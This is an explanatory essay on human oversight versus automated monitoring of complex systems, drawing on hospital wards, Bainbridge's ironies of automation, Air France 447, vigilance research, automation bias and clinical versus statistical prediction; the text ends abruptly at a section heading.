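# Human oversight and automated monitoring of complex adaptive systems

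## What does it mean to monitor a complex adaptive system, and what would losing nuance mean?

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to outside pressure. Hospitals, financial markets, ecosystems, online platforms and groups of AI agents are all examples. Monitoring such a system means observing it continuously or repeatedly to notice when something needs attention. Oversight adds the judgement and authority to act on the findings.

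People used to do nearly all of this work, but automated monitors now do a growing part of it. These monitors are rules, statistical models or AI systems that watch another system and raise alerts or act. The shift has led to a dispute about whether automation can replace attentive people without losing information that matters. A related dispute is whether oversight should belong to an outside authority with set targets or to the people who live and work inside the system. Those who want to keep people watching often appeal to "nuance", but the word is of little use until someone says what evidence would count against it.

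### A ward as a complex adaptive system

*The challenge of complexity in health care* (Plsek and Greenhalgh, 2001) explained a complex adaptive system to doctors as a collection of individual agents that are free to act in ways nobody can fully predict, and whose actions change the circumstances of all the others. Examples include an immune system, a termite colony, and almost any group of people who work together.

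In an imaginary hospital ward with 28 beds, the nurses take blood pressures late on a short-staffed night. A patient who is getting worse therefore goes unnoticed for longer and needs more care once somebody notices, which leaves even less nursing time for the other 27. Braithwaite, Mannion and colleagues (2026), in *Moving from change agents to improvement architects through the Four Cs model*, call this a positive feedback loop, in which a change amplifies itself. The ward also has negative feedback loops, which dampen changes. For example, when beds run short, doctors send home the patients who are nearly ready to go.

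The ward also adapts, including to being monitored, so the monitor becomes part of the system. Suppose the hospital installs an alarm that sounds whenever a heart rate passes 120. Within a month, the staff know which patients set it off for no good reason, and they walk to those beds instead of running. If managers start to publish the number of falls, nurses may respond by keeping unsteady patients in bed. This lowers the number of falls, but the patients slowly lose the strength to walk.

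Complex systems also produce effects that no single part explains, which is usually called emergence. Every afternoon at four the ward jams, and new patients wait in corridors for beds whose occupants are dressed and ready to leave. The pharmacist prepares prescriptions in batches, the ambulance service takes bookings only until noon, and the consultants finish their rounds at one. Each arrangement is sensible, but together they cause the jam. A ward may also have a tipping point, so that it copes with 26 patients but can't function with 28.

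Plsek and Greenhalgh conclude that better models and more analysis will never reveal exactly what a complex adaptive system is about to do, so people have to watch what it does. This seems right if "exactly" is taken literally. Statistical prediction can still work, and they accept that such systems often follow an overall pattern. They describe a widower with diabetes who keeps coming back to his doctor, mostly for a chat. Anyone can predict that he will visit again soon, though not on which date. Automated monitors do well at predicting patterns of this kind.

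### Five steps, each open to a person or a machine

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch the effect of their intervention. Monitoring can fail if the right information is unavailable, or if the overseer doesn't detect it or misinterprets it. If we split monitoring into these three parts and merge risk assessment with the decision, the loop has five steps: availability, detection, interpretation, decision and intervention.

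| Step | A person on the ward | A machine on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | A nurse sees grey skin and hears short answers | A finger clip measures blood oxygen |
| Notice | The nurse stops at a bed she meant to walk past | Software flags a reading below a limit |
| Interpret | The nurse suspects a hidden bleed | A model turns several readings into a risk score |
| Judge | A doctor decides that this cannot wait until morning | A rule compares the score with a threshold |
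| Intervene | The doctor moves the patient to intensive care | A pump stops an infusion |

Any mixture is possible, so "automating oversight" is vague unless one says which step is automated. Where information is lost also affects how easily it can be recovered. If no instrument records the colour of a patient's skin, no model at a later step can recover it. If a model produces a finely graded score and a rule reduces it to yes or no, the loss happens at the fourth step and is easy to repair.

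The steps also run at different speeds. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist corrects one report today, while a clinical safety officer looks for drift in the tool's performance over many patients. They need different information and have different powers. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A nurse who can see that something is wrong with a pump but has no authority to stop it can monitor the pump but can't oversee it.

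### Oversight, control and the loop

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that laws and standards treat "oversight" and "control" as the same thing. They propose distinguishing the two by timing and level. Control is operational, happens before or during an operation, and aims to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. On the ward, a fixed upper limit on the dose a pump will deliver is control, while a monthly review of every fall is oversight.

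A nurse who watches the pump through the night, ready to stop it, falls in between. Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight, in which a person's monitoring triggers a control, and they note that oversight can prevent harm only if a control is available. They also acknowledge that the border between oversight and control depends on how one defines the system. If a factory line has a human inspector at the end, the inspector oversees the system when it is defined as the machines alone, but is part of a controlled process when it is defined as the whole line. Management chooses the definition, and that choice can affect how people run the line.

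Where the person stands relative to the automated process matters as much as the label:

- *In the loop*, the process waits for a person. A nurse confirms each dose before the pump delivers it.
- *On the loop*, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. A nurse sits in front of a screen that shows all the pumps.
- *Over the loop* (Manheim and Homewood write "above"), a person sets the terms and leaves single events to the automation. A senior pharmacist decides which alarms go to whom and how much the pumps may adjust unaided, and changes those rules as conditions change.

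None of these positions guarantees meaningful oversight. A person in the loop whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided provides, in Manheim and Homewood's phrase, "a veneer of human oversight". A person on the loop needs to understand what the system is doing and have time to react, which rules out fast processes such as fuel injection in a car engine. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can usefully watch a language model change the code of a large program in real time, since even the program's developers often cannot tell what a change will do. They argue that every form of oversight requires the ability to detect failures.

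### Why rare problems make for bad alarms

Two numbers describe how well a watcher, whether a nurse or a program, detects problems. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that lead to an alert. Specificity is the share of harmless events that do not lead to an alert. A third number, the base rate, describes the system being monitored. It is the share of all events that are real problems.

A monitor that most buyers would consider excellent can still produce mostly false alerts when real problems are rare. If a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity watches 10,000 events, 10 of which are real problems, it flags 9 of the problems and 1% of the 9,990 harmless events, or about 100. Someone then has to investigate about 109 alerts, of which about one in twelve is real.

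The low base rate is the main reason so few of the alerts are real. If 100 of the 10,000 events were real problems, the same monitor would raise 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. To reach half at the original base rate, it would need a specificity of about 99.91%. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch the tenth case would make an even smaller share of the alerts real, because it would raise sensitivity but reduce specificity.

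The monitor is much more reliable when it gives no alert, missing only one patient in 9,891 events. Staff who learn from experience to doubt its alerts and trust its silence are right to do so, but this will fail them on the patient it missed. A second source of information that could tell the 9 true alerts from the 100 false ones would help.

### A test for lost nuance

A person's judgement might be such a source. Here, "nuance" means information in that judgement that helps predict the outcome even when the automated monitor's output is already known. We can test for it by checking whether the judgement predicts outcomes among cases that the monitor scored the same.

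Here is an invented example. A thousand patients share one risk score. The nurses worry about 100 of them, and 20 of those 100 deteriorate. Of the 900 who cause no worry, 18 deteriorate. The risk is 20% in one group and 2% in the other, whereas the score alone would put everybody at 3.8%. Had the worry contained nothing beyond the score, about 4 of the 100 would have deteriorated. A hospital that replaced the nurses with the score would lose the difference. (Researchers have studied nurses' worry on real wards, and the real figures are less tidy.)

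The nurses in this example are not especially good at prediction. Eighty of the 100 patients they worry about don't get worse, and they miss 18 of the 38 who do. A decent score could easily be more accurate across the whole hospital. But a judgement can be less accurate than a score overall and still contain information the score lacks. People usually decide whether to automate by comparing accuracy, which cannot show whether the judgement contains such information.

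Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, gave the idea a formal version, a test of conditional independence. Write $X$ for the information available to the algorithm, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ for the expert's prediction. The hypothesis under test is

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

which means that, given $X$, the expert's prediction and the outcome are independent. If the hypothesis holds, someone who knows $X$ learns nothing more about the outcome by asking the expert. If the data contradict it, the expert must be drawing on something outside $X$.

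An auditor pairs patients with identical $X$, then tosses a coin for each pair and swaps the doctor's two decisions on heads. The auditor counts the mistakes in the shuffled record and repeats the shuffling and counting many times. If the doctor knew only $X$, it was arbitrary which of two identical patients received which decision, so the real record should look like any of the shuffled ones. If the real record has fewer mistakes than almost all of them, that is evidence that the doctor knew something beyond $X$. In a simulation, Alur and colleagues gave an artificial expert one piece of private information and a crude way of using it. The expert's mean squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33), but the test still detected the private information in 94% of runs.

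They then applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The benchmark was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which converts nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

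| Rule for admission | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On accuracy the doctors come out badly. They admit nearly everyone, evidently because they would rather fill a bed than miss a serious bleed, and a simple cut-off catches almost as many bad outcomes with fewer wasted admissions. (Even so, close to half of their admissions were justified, against one alert in twelve for the far more specific monitor above. A base rate of 42% is very forgiving.)

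The test gave a different result. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would make no difference, because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, a swap would have added mistakes in 42 and removed them in 2, so the doctors had nearly always distinguished correctly between the patients in these pairs. If they had used no information beyond the nine inputs, the chance of doing this well would be below one in a thousand. Pairing patients by total score alone gave a similar result, with swaps adding mistakes in 36 pairs and removing them in 3.

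This is good evidence that the doctors knew something the score did not contain. A likely candidate is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out and the hospital's records may lack. However, the decision to admit may itself raise the chance of recording a bad outcome, because a patient at home cannot have the urgent procedure that counts as one. Alur and colleagues answer that a separate specialist decides on the procedure and that mistaken discharges show up as readmissions, though they could not see patients who returned to a different hospital system. Their answer reduces the problem but does not remove it, so the 42 to 2 figure may make the doctors look somewhat better than they were.

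### What the test cannot show

The result rules out every algorithm that uses only those nine inputs, however complex, but not one that uses a tenth. If the doctors' advantage comes from asking about blood thinners, the hospital can add a box to the form, and the score can then capture part of the nuance. When $X$ is only the total score, the conclusion is weaker still, because a better formula over the same nine inputs might close the gap. What nuance is lost therefore always depends on the monitor. These patients came in between 2014 and 2018, and the finding should not be applied to a system that can process the doctor's notes or a recording of the consultation without repeating the test.

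In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tested the doctors' decisions against a somewhat stronger benchmark, using the same patients. They sorted the patients into seven groups, built so that no decision tree at most three splits deep could do much to separate good outcomes from bad within a group. The doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the groups, but adding them to the prediction lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

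The two findings are consistent because the gain their theorem guarantees within a group is only about four times the square of the covariance between decision and outcome. A covariance of 0.04 guarantees a gain of 0.0064, so nuance can be real and still add little on average. Nuance can also be concentrated in one group. A policy that left just one of the seven groups to the doctors automated 86% of decisions and cut the rate of needless admission from 77% to 54%, but its sensitivity was 97.4%, below the 99% standard in clinical guidelines.

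Information may also leave the decision unchanged. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the machine's preferred action after learning what the person knows. They call this loss boundary regret, and it is zero unless the person's information moves the estimated risk across the threshold at which a different action becomes best.

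For the thousand patients, suppose a visit from a senior doctor counts as a loss of 1 unit and always averts the harm, while an unattended deterioration counts as a loss of 10. A visit is then worthwhile when the risk exceeds 10%. Using the score alone, the doctor visits nobody, and the 38 deteriorations add up to a loss of 380. If the doctor visits the 100 patients who worry the nurses, the visits add 100 and the 18 missed cases add 180, so acting on the worry reduces the total loss by 100. If a deterioration counts as only 4, the threshold rises to 25%, and even the worrying patients fall below it. If it counts as 100, every patient should get a visit whether or not the nurses are worried. The nurses know the same amount in all three cases, but their knowledge reduces the loss only in the first.

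Shah and colleagues found this pattern when they analyzed five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays alongside a neural network's output. On average, the readings improved the network's predictions considerably. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the cases where predictions improved more also tended to be those where the reading was more valuable to the decision. When a miss was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, this link disappeared. With the weights reversed, the readings had no estimated decision value for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The "truth" for each image was the majority view of the other four radiologists, so some of the measured expertise may be agreement among colleagues. The argument does not depend on that, but it does assume a fixed list of actions. A nurse's worry might lead someone to measure something new or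 to ask whether the ward is monitoring the right thing, and the calculation does not account for either.

Adaptation causes the most trouble. Alur and colleagues assume in both studies that the prediction does not affect the outcome, which they say is often false in practice. On a ward, a worried nurse calls a doctor, the doctor acts, and the patient recovers. In the data, her worry looks like a false alarm. The better doctors respond to nurses' worry, the less that worry will seem to predict. If a manager stopped asking nurses for that reason, patients would suffer the harm that their warnings had been preventing. Small samples can also hide expertise. In simulations with 200 cases in which $X$ was useless, an expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to detect the expertise in four runs out of five.

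## Why do people miss things when they watch automated systems?

Alur and colleagues tested the judgement of doctors who had examined their bleeding patients themselves. If the doctors had only watched a program make the decisions, they might have asked fewer questions and known less. How well people judge while doing a job is therefore a poor guide to how well they will monitor a machine doing it.

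### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained the problem for industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to automate the operator's work. The designer can't automate some tasks, so the operator keeps them, however badly they fit together. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

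Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth around the target. Operators who have spent a long time only watching lose their timing and become more like beginners. If they take over and the process starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the swings are caused by a fault in the plant or by their own corrections.

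Operators also need to understand the plant, and people forget knowledge they don't use. Besides this general knowledge, they need a current picture of what the plant is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge notes that people who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do so.

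Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they have to do something unusual. This takes more skill than normal operation, and they have had less practice.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could do the monitoring, though it seems easier. She wrote that nobody can keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

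Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. The plant uses the computer because it works faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator can't repeat its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for a slow drift, so that the readings look normal until the drift is too large to correct. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

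She based the argument on studies of operators and pilots, and on cases such as a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She did not test the whole argument in an experiment. The more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. The first operators of an automated plant have often run it by hand, and the plant may work well for years because of skills their successors will never acquire.

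### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Official French investigators reconstructed the handover from automation to pilots almost second by second.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The plane was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when ice crystals most likely blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other said they had lost the speed readings.

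The plane climbed and slowed. Within a minute of the disconnection it had begun to stall, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and the recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

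The original fault, a wrong speed on the left-hand display, lasted only 29 seconds. Neither copilot called for the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both had practised it in a simulator, but neither had trained to use it or to fly by hand at high altitude.

The instruments made the diagnosis harder. The plane's computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed but displayed no message that made this clear to the crew. They also ignored readings of the wings' angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning while the plane was deep in a stall. When the copilot did lower the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

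The accident supports Bainbridge's points about taking over more than her points about monitoring. The copilots noticed the failure almost immediately, but they didn't understand it and flew badly in conditions they had no training for. The investigators also pointed to surprise, poor coordination between the copilots, and warnings that were hard to interpret. Other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the same airspeed procedure, so the weakness was not unique to these two pilots. A single accident can't show how often handovers fail or how many accidents autopilots prevent.

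### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved one step every second around a blank white face. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred moves. Some volunteers watched for two hours, and others for two half-hour periods with a half-hour break between them.

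People who watched for two hours missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance did not recover. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy falls by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declines more slowly. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes.

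A 10 percent drop is a problem if the missed signal is a submarine, but it is far from the impossibility that Bainbridge described. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found only a small loss when the signals were stationary. Moving signals, such as the clock's, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. But Teichner had little faith in the studies. Few measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and most gave the volunteers hardly any practice. None met Teichner's original standards, so he had to relax those standards.

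Clock tests are much simpler than a hospital or a market. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but their detection rate declined little or not at all. In another experiment, with three displays, detection declined unusually steeply. For complex systems, then, the overall rate of misses may matter more than how much detection declines during a shift.

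Researchers still disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute back to the early 1960s, when psychologists began to apply signal detection theory. Watchers might become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary move, or they might become more reluctant to report a skip when they are unsure. The theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. It assumes that signals produce stronger evidence on average than ordinary events, and measures the ability to tell them apart as

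$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma},$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the average strengths of the evidence and $\sigma$ is the spread, taken to be the same for both.

Suppose a watcher first reports 84% of the skips and wrongly reports 2.3% of the ordinary moves as skips. An hour later the figures are 69% and 0.6%. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, $d'$ is 3 both times. The watcher can tell skips from ordinary moves as well as before, but now needs more evidence before reporting a skip.

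In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory had volunteers judge flashes of light and say how sure they were, and found that the volunteers grew more reluctant to report a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that occasionally paused, and found a fall in $d'$, the measure of how well people tell signals from non-signals. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while. They would then neither report signals nor raise false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater reluctance and reduced ability. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the most recent analyses support greater reluctance and lapses of attention more consistently than a loss of ability.

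The right remedy depends on why people miss things. A brighter display won't help someone who has looked away, and rest may not help someone who has learned that reports are usually wrong. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored performance completely, which supports rotating the people who watch. However, much of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, so half-hour turns would not avoid it. Frequent rotation also conflicts with Bainbridge's point about the running picture, because building one can take up to half an hour and the watcher would then leave just as it was ready.

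Mackworth also tried to encourage the volunteers. A telephone message urging them to try harder sharply improved their performance, though waiting for the call had made it worse. Telling them that an aircraft was entering a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, had no effect. Feedback on their performance also helped, but in real monitoring nobody can give immediate feedback on a problem nobody has noticed.

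### Rare targets

People also miss more when there is less to find, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, in pictures rather like X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. With rare targets, they became quick to answer that nothing was there and often stopped searching too soon. (This differs from inattentional blindness, in which people overlook something they were not looking for.)

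Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which volunteers looked at rows of six discs and reported when one disc was larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people detected more of them but also raised more false alarms, so they had probably become more willing to report one.

A low base rate therefore makes most of an automated monitor's alerts false, as calculated earlier, and makes the people who check more likely to miss real problems. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, a person searching 10,000 bags, 100 of which contained a target, would miss 30 targets. At the miss rate for common targets, the person would miss 7. The volunteers were not professional screeners and no one was in danger, so the exact numbers may not apply at an airport. People who approve the actions of AI agents one by one face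 the same difficulty, because almost all of the actions are harmless.

One remedy is to plant test cases. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags so that screeners see more targets. Because the airport knows which images it planted, it can also give screeners feedback and measure how many they miss. The benefit may outlast the test cases. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who started with frequent signals still did better after the signals became rare.

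Raising the base rate substantially takes many test cases. In the earlier example, a monitor watched 10,000 events, of which 10 were real problems. Raising the share of targets to 10% would take 1,100 planted fakes, or 110 for every real problem. A short burst of test cases at the start of a shift would require fewer.

Bainbridge warned against faking failures of the computer because operators would stop trusting it. Her warning applies less to a fake weapon in a suitcase, which tests the screener without making the scanner look faulty. A more serious limit of such tests is that people can only plant problems they have already thought of, and in a system that adapts, the next serious problem may look unfamiliar.

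### Following the machine's advice

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, many people who monitor systems today are shown a machine's findings, which creates the risk of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image had a suggested category beside it, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

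| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Radiologists at all three levels of experience did about equally well when the machine gave good advice. With bad advice, even the most experienced chose the wrong category more than half the time. At these rates, a hospital that relied on its newest radiologists to catch the machine's mistakes would catch one in five.

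The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. The radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, with no patient waiting for the result. After the first ten, the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would accept. That high error rate probably makes the result more worrying, since people tend to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

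People may miss less when they have to answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among volunteers who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Adding a second person is less promising, because people often put less effort into a monitoring task when they share it.

People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

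### Losing the skill

People who rely on a machine to detect things may become worse at noticing them without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

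Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

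The study can't establish that the AI caused this large drop, because patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. The patients may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they had grown used to seeing the machine's marks. In that case they might recover quickly, though patients would be no better off until then.

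Bainbridge's remedy for skill loss was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was unrealistic, but it is unclear how much practice is enough. The doctors in the Polish study did the 648 later procedures without AI, about 34 each. If the AI caused the decline, this much regular practice did not prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, because a doctor who misses an adenoma normally has no way of knowing.

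Simulators have a different weakness because nobody can program a fault that nobody understands. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies for extreme situations instead of set responses to particular failures. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to provide intelligence.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that their own field, which studies how people work with machines, has mostly treated variation in human performance as a defect and has tried to reduce it through training, procedures, design and automation. But real work never quite matches the plan, and people keep systems running by adjusting to the difference.

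In one example from heart surgery, the default setup of a new monitoring system made it hard to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians connected the cables, labelled the channels and rearranged the display so that the doctors could see what they needed. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the equipment never started up that way. Anyone who counted departures from the standard setup as errors would have counted this rearrangement, even though it made the monitor useful.

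The example shows that variation can be valuable, but not how often. The copilot of Air France 447 also departed from the procedure, with fatal results. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation has to stay within acceptable limits. To find out where it helps, they suggest asking the people who do the work questions such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". This is sensible, though it will be easier to tell a useful adjustment from a dangerous one after the outcome is known. Their argument also gives another reason to worry about lost skill, because people who no longer do the work have fewer chances to learn which adjustments it needs.

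### When is a human monitor worth having?

Some researchers on algorithmic decision-making conclude that whether people miss things that matter depends mainly on how reliable the system is. When a system makes frequent mistakes, people stay alert. When it makes far fewer mistakes than a competent person, it does little harm if they relax. The dangerous systems are those in between, which are right often enough that people stop checking but wrong often enough that the missed errors matter. In high-stakes work, these researchers would not let such a system make the decisions while a person merely watches.

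The mammography results allow a rough calculation. Let $p$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $a$ the person's accuracy when the suggestion is right, and $c$ the person's accuracy when it is wrong. A person who makes the final decision beats the machine alone only if

$$pa + (1-p)c > p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{c}{1-a+c}.$$

If the machine's suggestions were correct more than about 72% of the time, very experienced radiologists would spoil more correct suggestions than they fixed wrong ones. For inexperienced radiologists, the limit is about 49%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable machine the same way and that all mistakes are equally serious. In screening, a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look, so a person who corrected a few dangerous errors could still be worth having.

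The same researchers suggest dividing the work so that the person has real work to do. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme planned such a system in 2018. The scheme receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software can accept simple claims by itself but can't reject any, and it passes the complicated ones to staff. Staff don't have to watch it approve simple claims, such as those for stitches. If it wrongly accepts a claim, the scheme loses some money, but no injured person goes without help.

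An obviously weak system can also be useful as a second opinion, provided that the person still makes the whole decision. This would suit cases where the machine has information that the person lacks. This arrangement may not stay safe, however, because people will gradually start to rely on the system as it improves.

Leaving a very reliable machine alone is a problem because its reliability is an average of its past performance. The bleeding study showed that a person can be less accurate than a score and still know something the score leaves out. Reliability can also change when the system being watched changes. If a ward starts admitting a different kind of patient, an excellent monitor may become only a good one after the staff have stopped checking it.

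## When does automated pattern recognition beat expert judgement, and when does it fail?

In Alur and colleagues' study of patients with bleeding, doctors' admission decisions were less accurate than a score that can be added up by hand. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since before 1954, and the formulas have usually done as well or better.

### Formulas against clinicians

In a 1954 monograph, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success, reoffending or violence. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines it, so everyone who applies the formula gets the same answer. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part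 of the information the clinicians had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. By the count in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Automation also has the advantage where accuracy is equal, because a rule costs almost nothing to apply and a psychologist's time is expensive.

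Some psychologists objected to predicting individuals' behaviour from group statistics. In the 1940s Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because each person has their own history. But someone who has to make predictions about a hundred such people will make the fewest mistakes by predicting that all of them will reoffend, unless there is some way to tell which twenty won't.

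Allport's objection therefore comes down to whether experts can tell such cases apart, which a comparison of overall accuracy can't settle.

### Why simple rules win

When people judge the same case twice, they often reach different conclusions. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinicians used the results of a personality test with 11 scales to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's own judgements. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on.

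To see how a copy can beat the original, split a clinician's judgement $J$ into the part $M$ that the formula reproduces and a remainder $e$. If $e$ is unrelated to both $M$ and the outcome $Y$, the correlations satisfy

$$r(J,Y) = r(M,Y) \times r(J,M).$$

Suppose the formula's output correlates at 0.5 with the outcome and at 0.8 with the clinician's judgements. The clinician's judgements then correlate at only 0.4 with the outcome, so the formula does better simply by leaving out $e$.

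The remainder includes the effects of tiredness, mood and the previous case, as well as anything the clinician knows that the formula can't express. For Goldberg's clinicians, the noise evidently outweighed the knowledge. But they saw only the test results and had little chance to know anything else, so the experiment is weak evidence about a psychologist who has talked to the patient. Meehl's review is better evidence on that point, because many of the clinicians in it had extra information and were still less accurate than the statistical methods.

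Rules also weight the evidence better. Meehl complained that clinicians forgot the base rate when thinking about one patient. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced baseball scouts who let a player's looks influence them too much. A statistical analysis can find signs too weak for a person to notice, and a rule then uses them the same way every time. This matters in lending, where few borrowers default and the warning signs are faint. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with algorithms, and Kahneman and Klein consider the result fairer, faster and cheaper.

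Rules have a different advantage in very predictable tasks, such as running the automatic trains at airports. A person could do the job almost perfectly, but their attention would occasionally lapse.

### The broken leg

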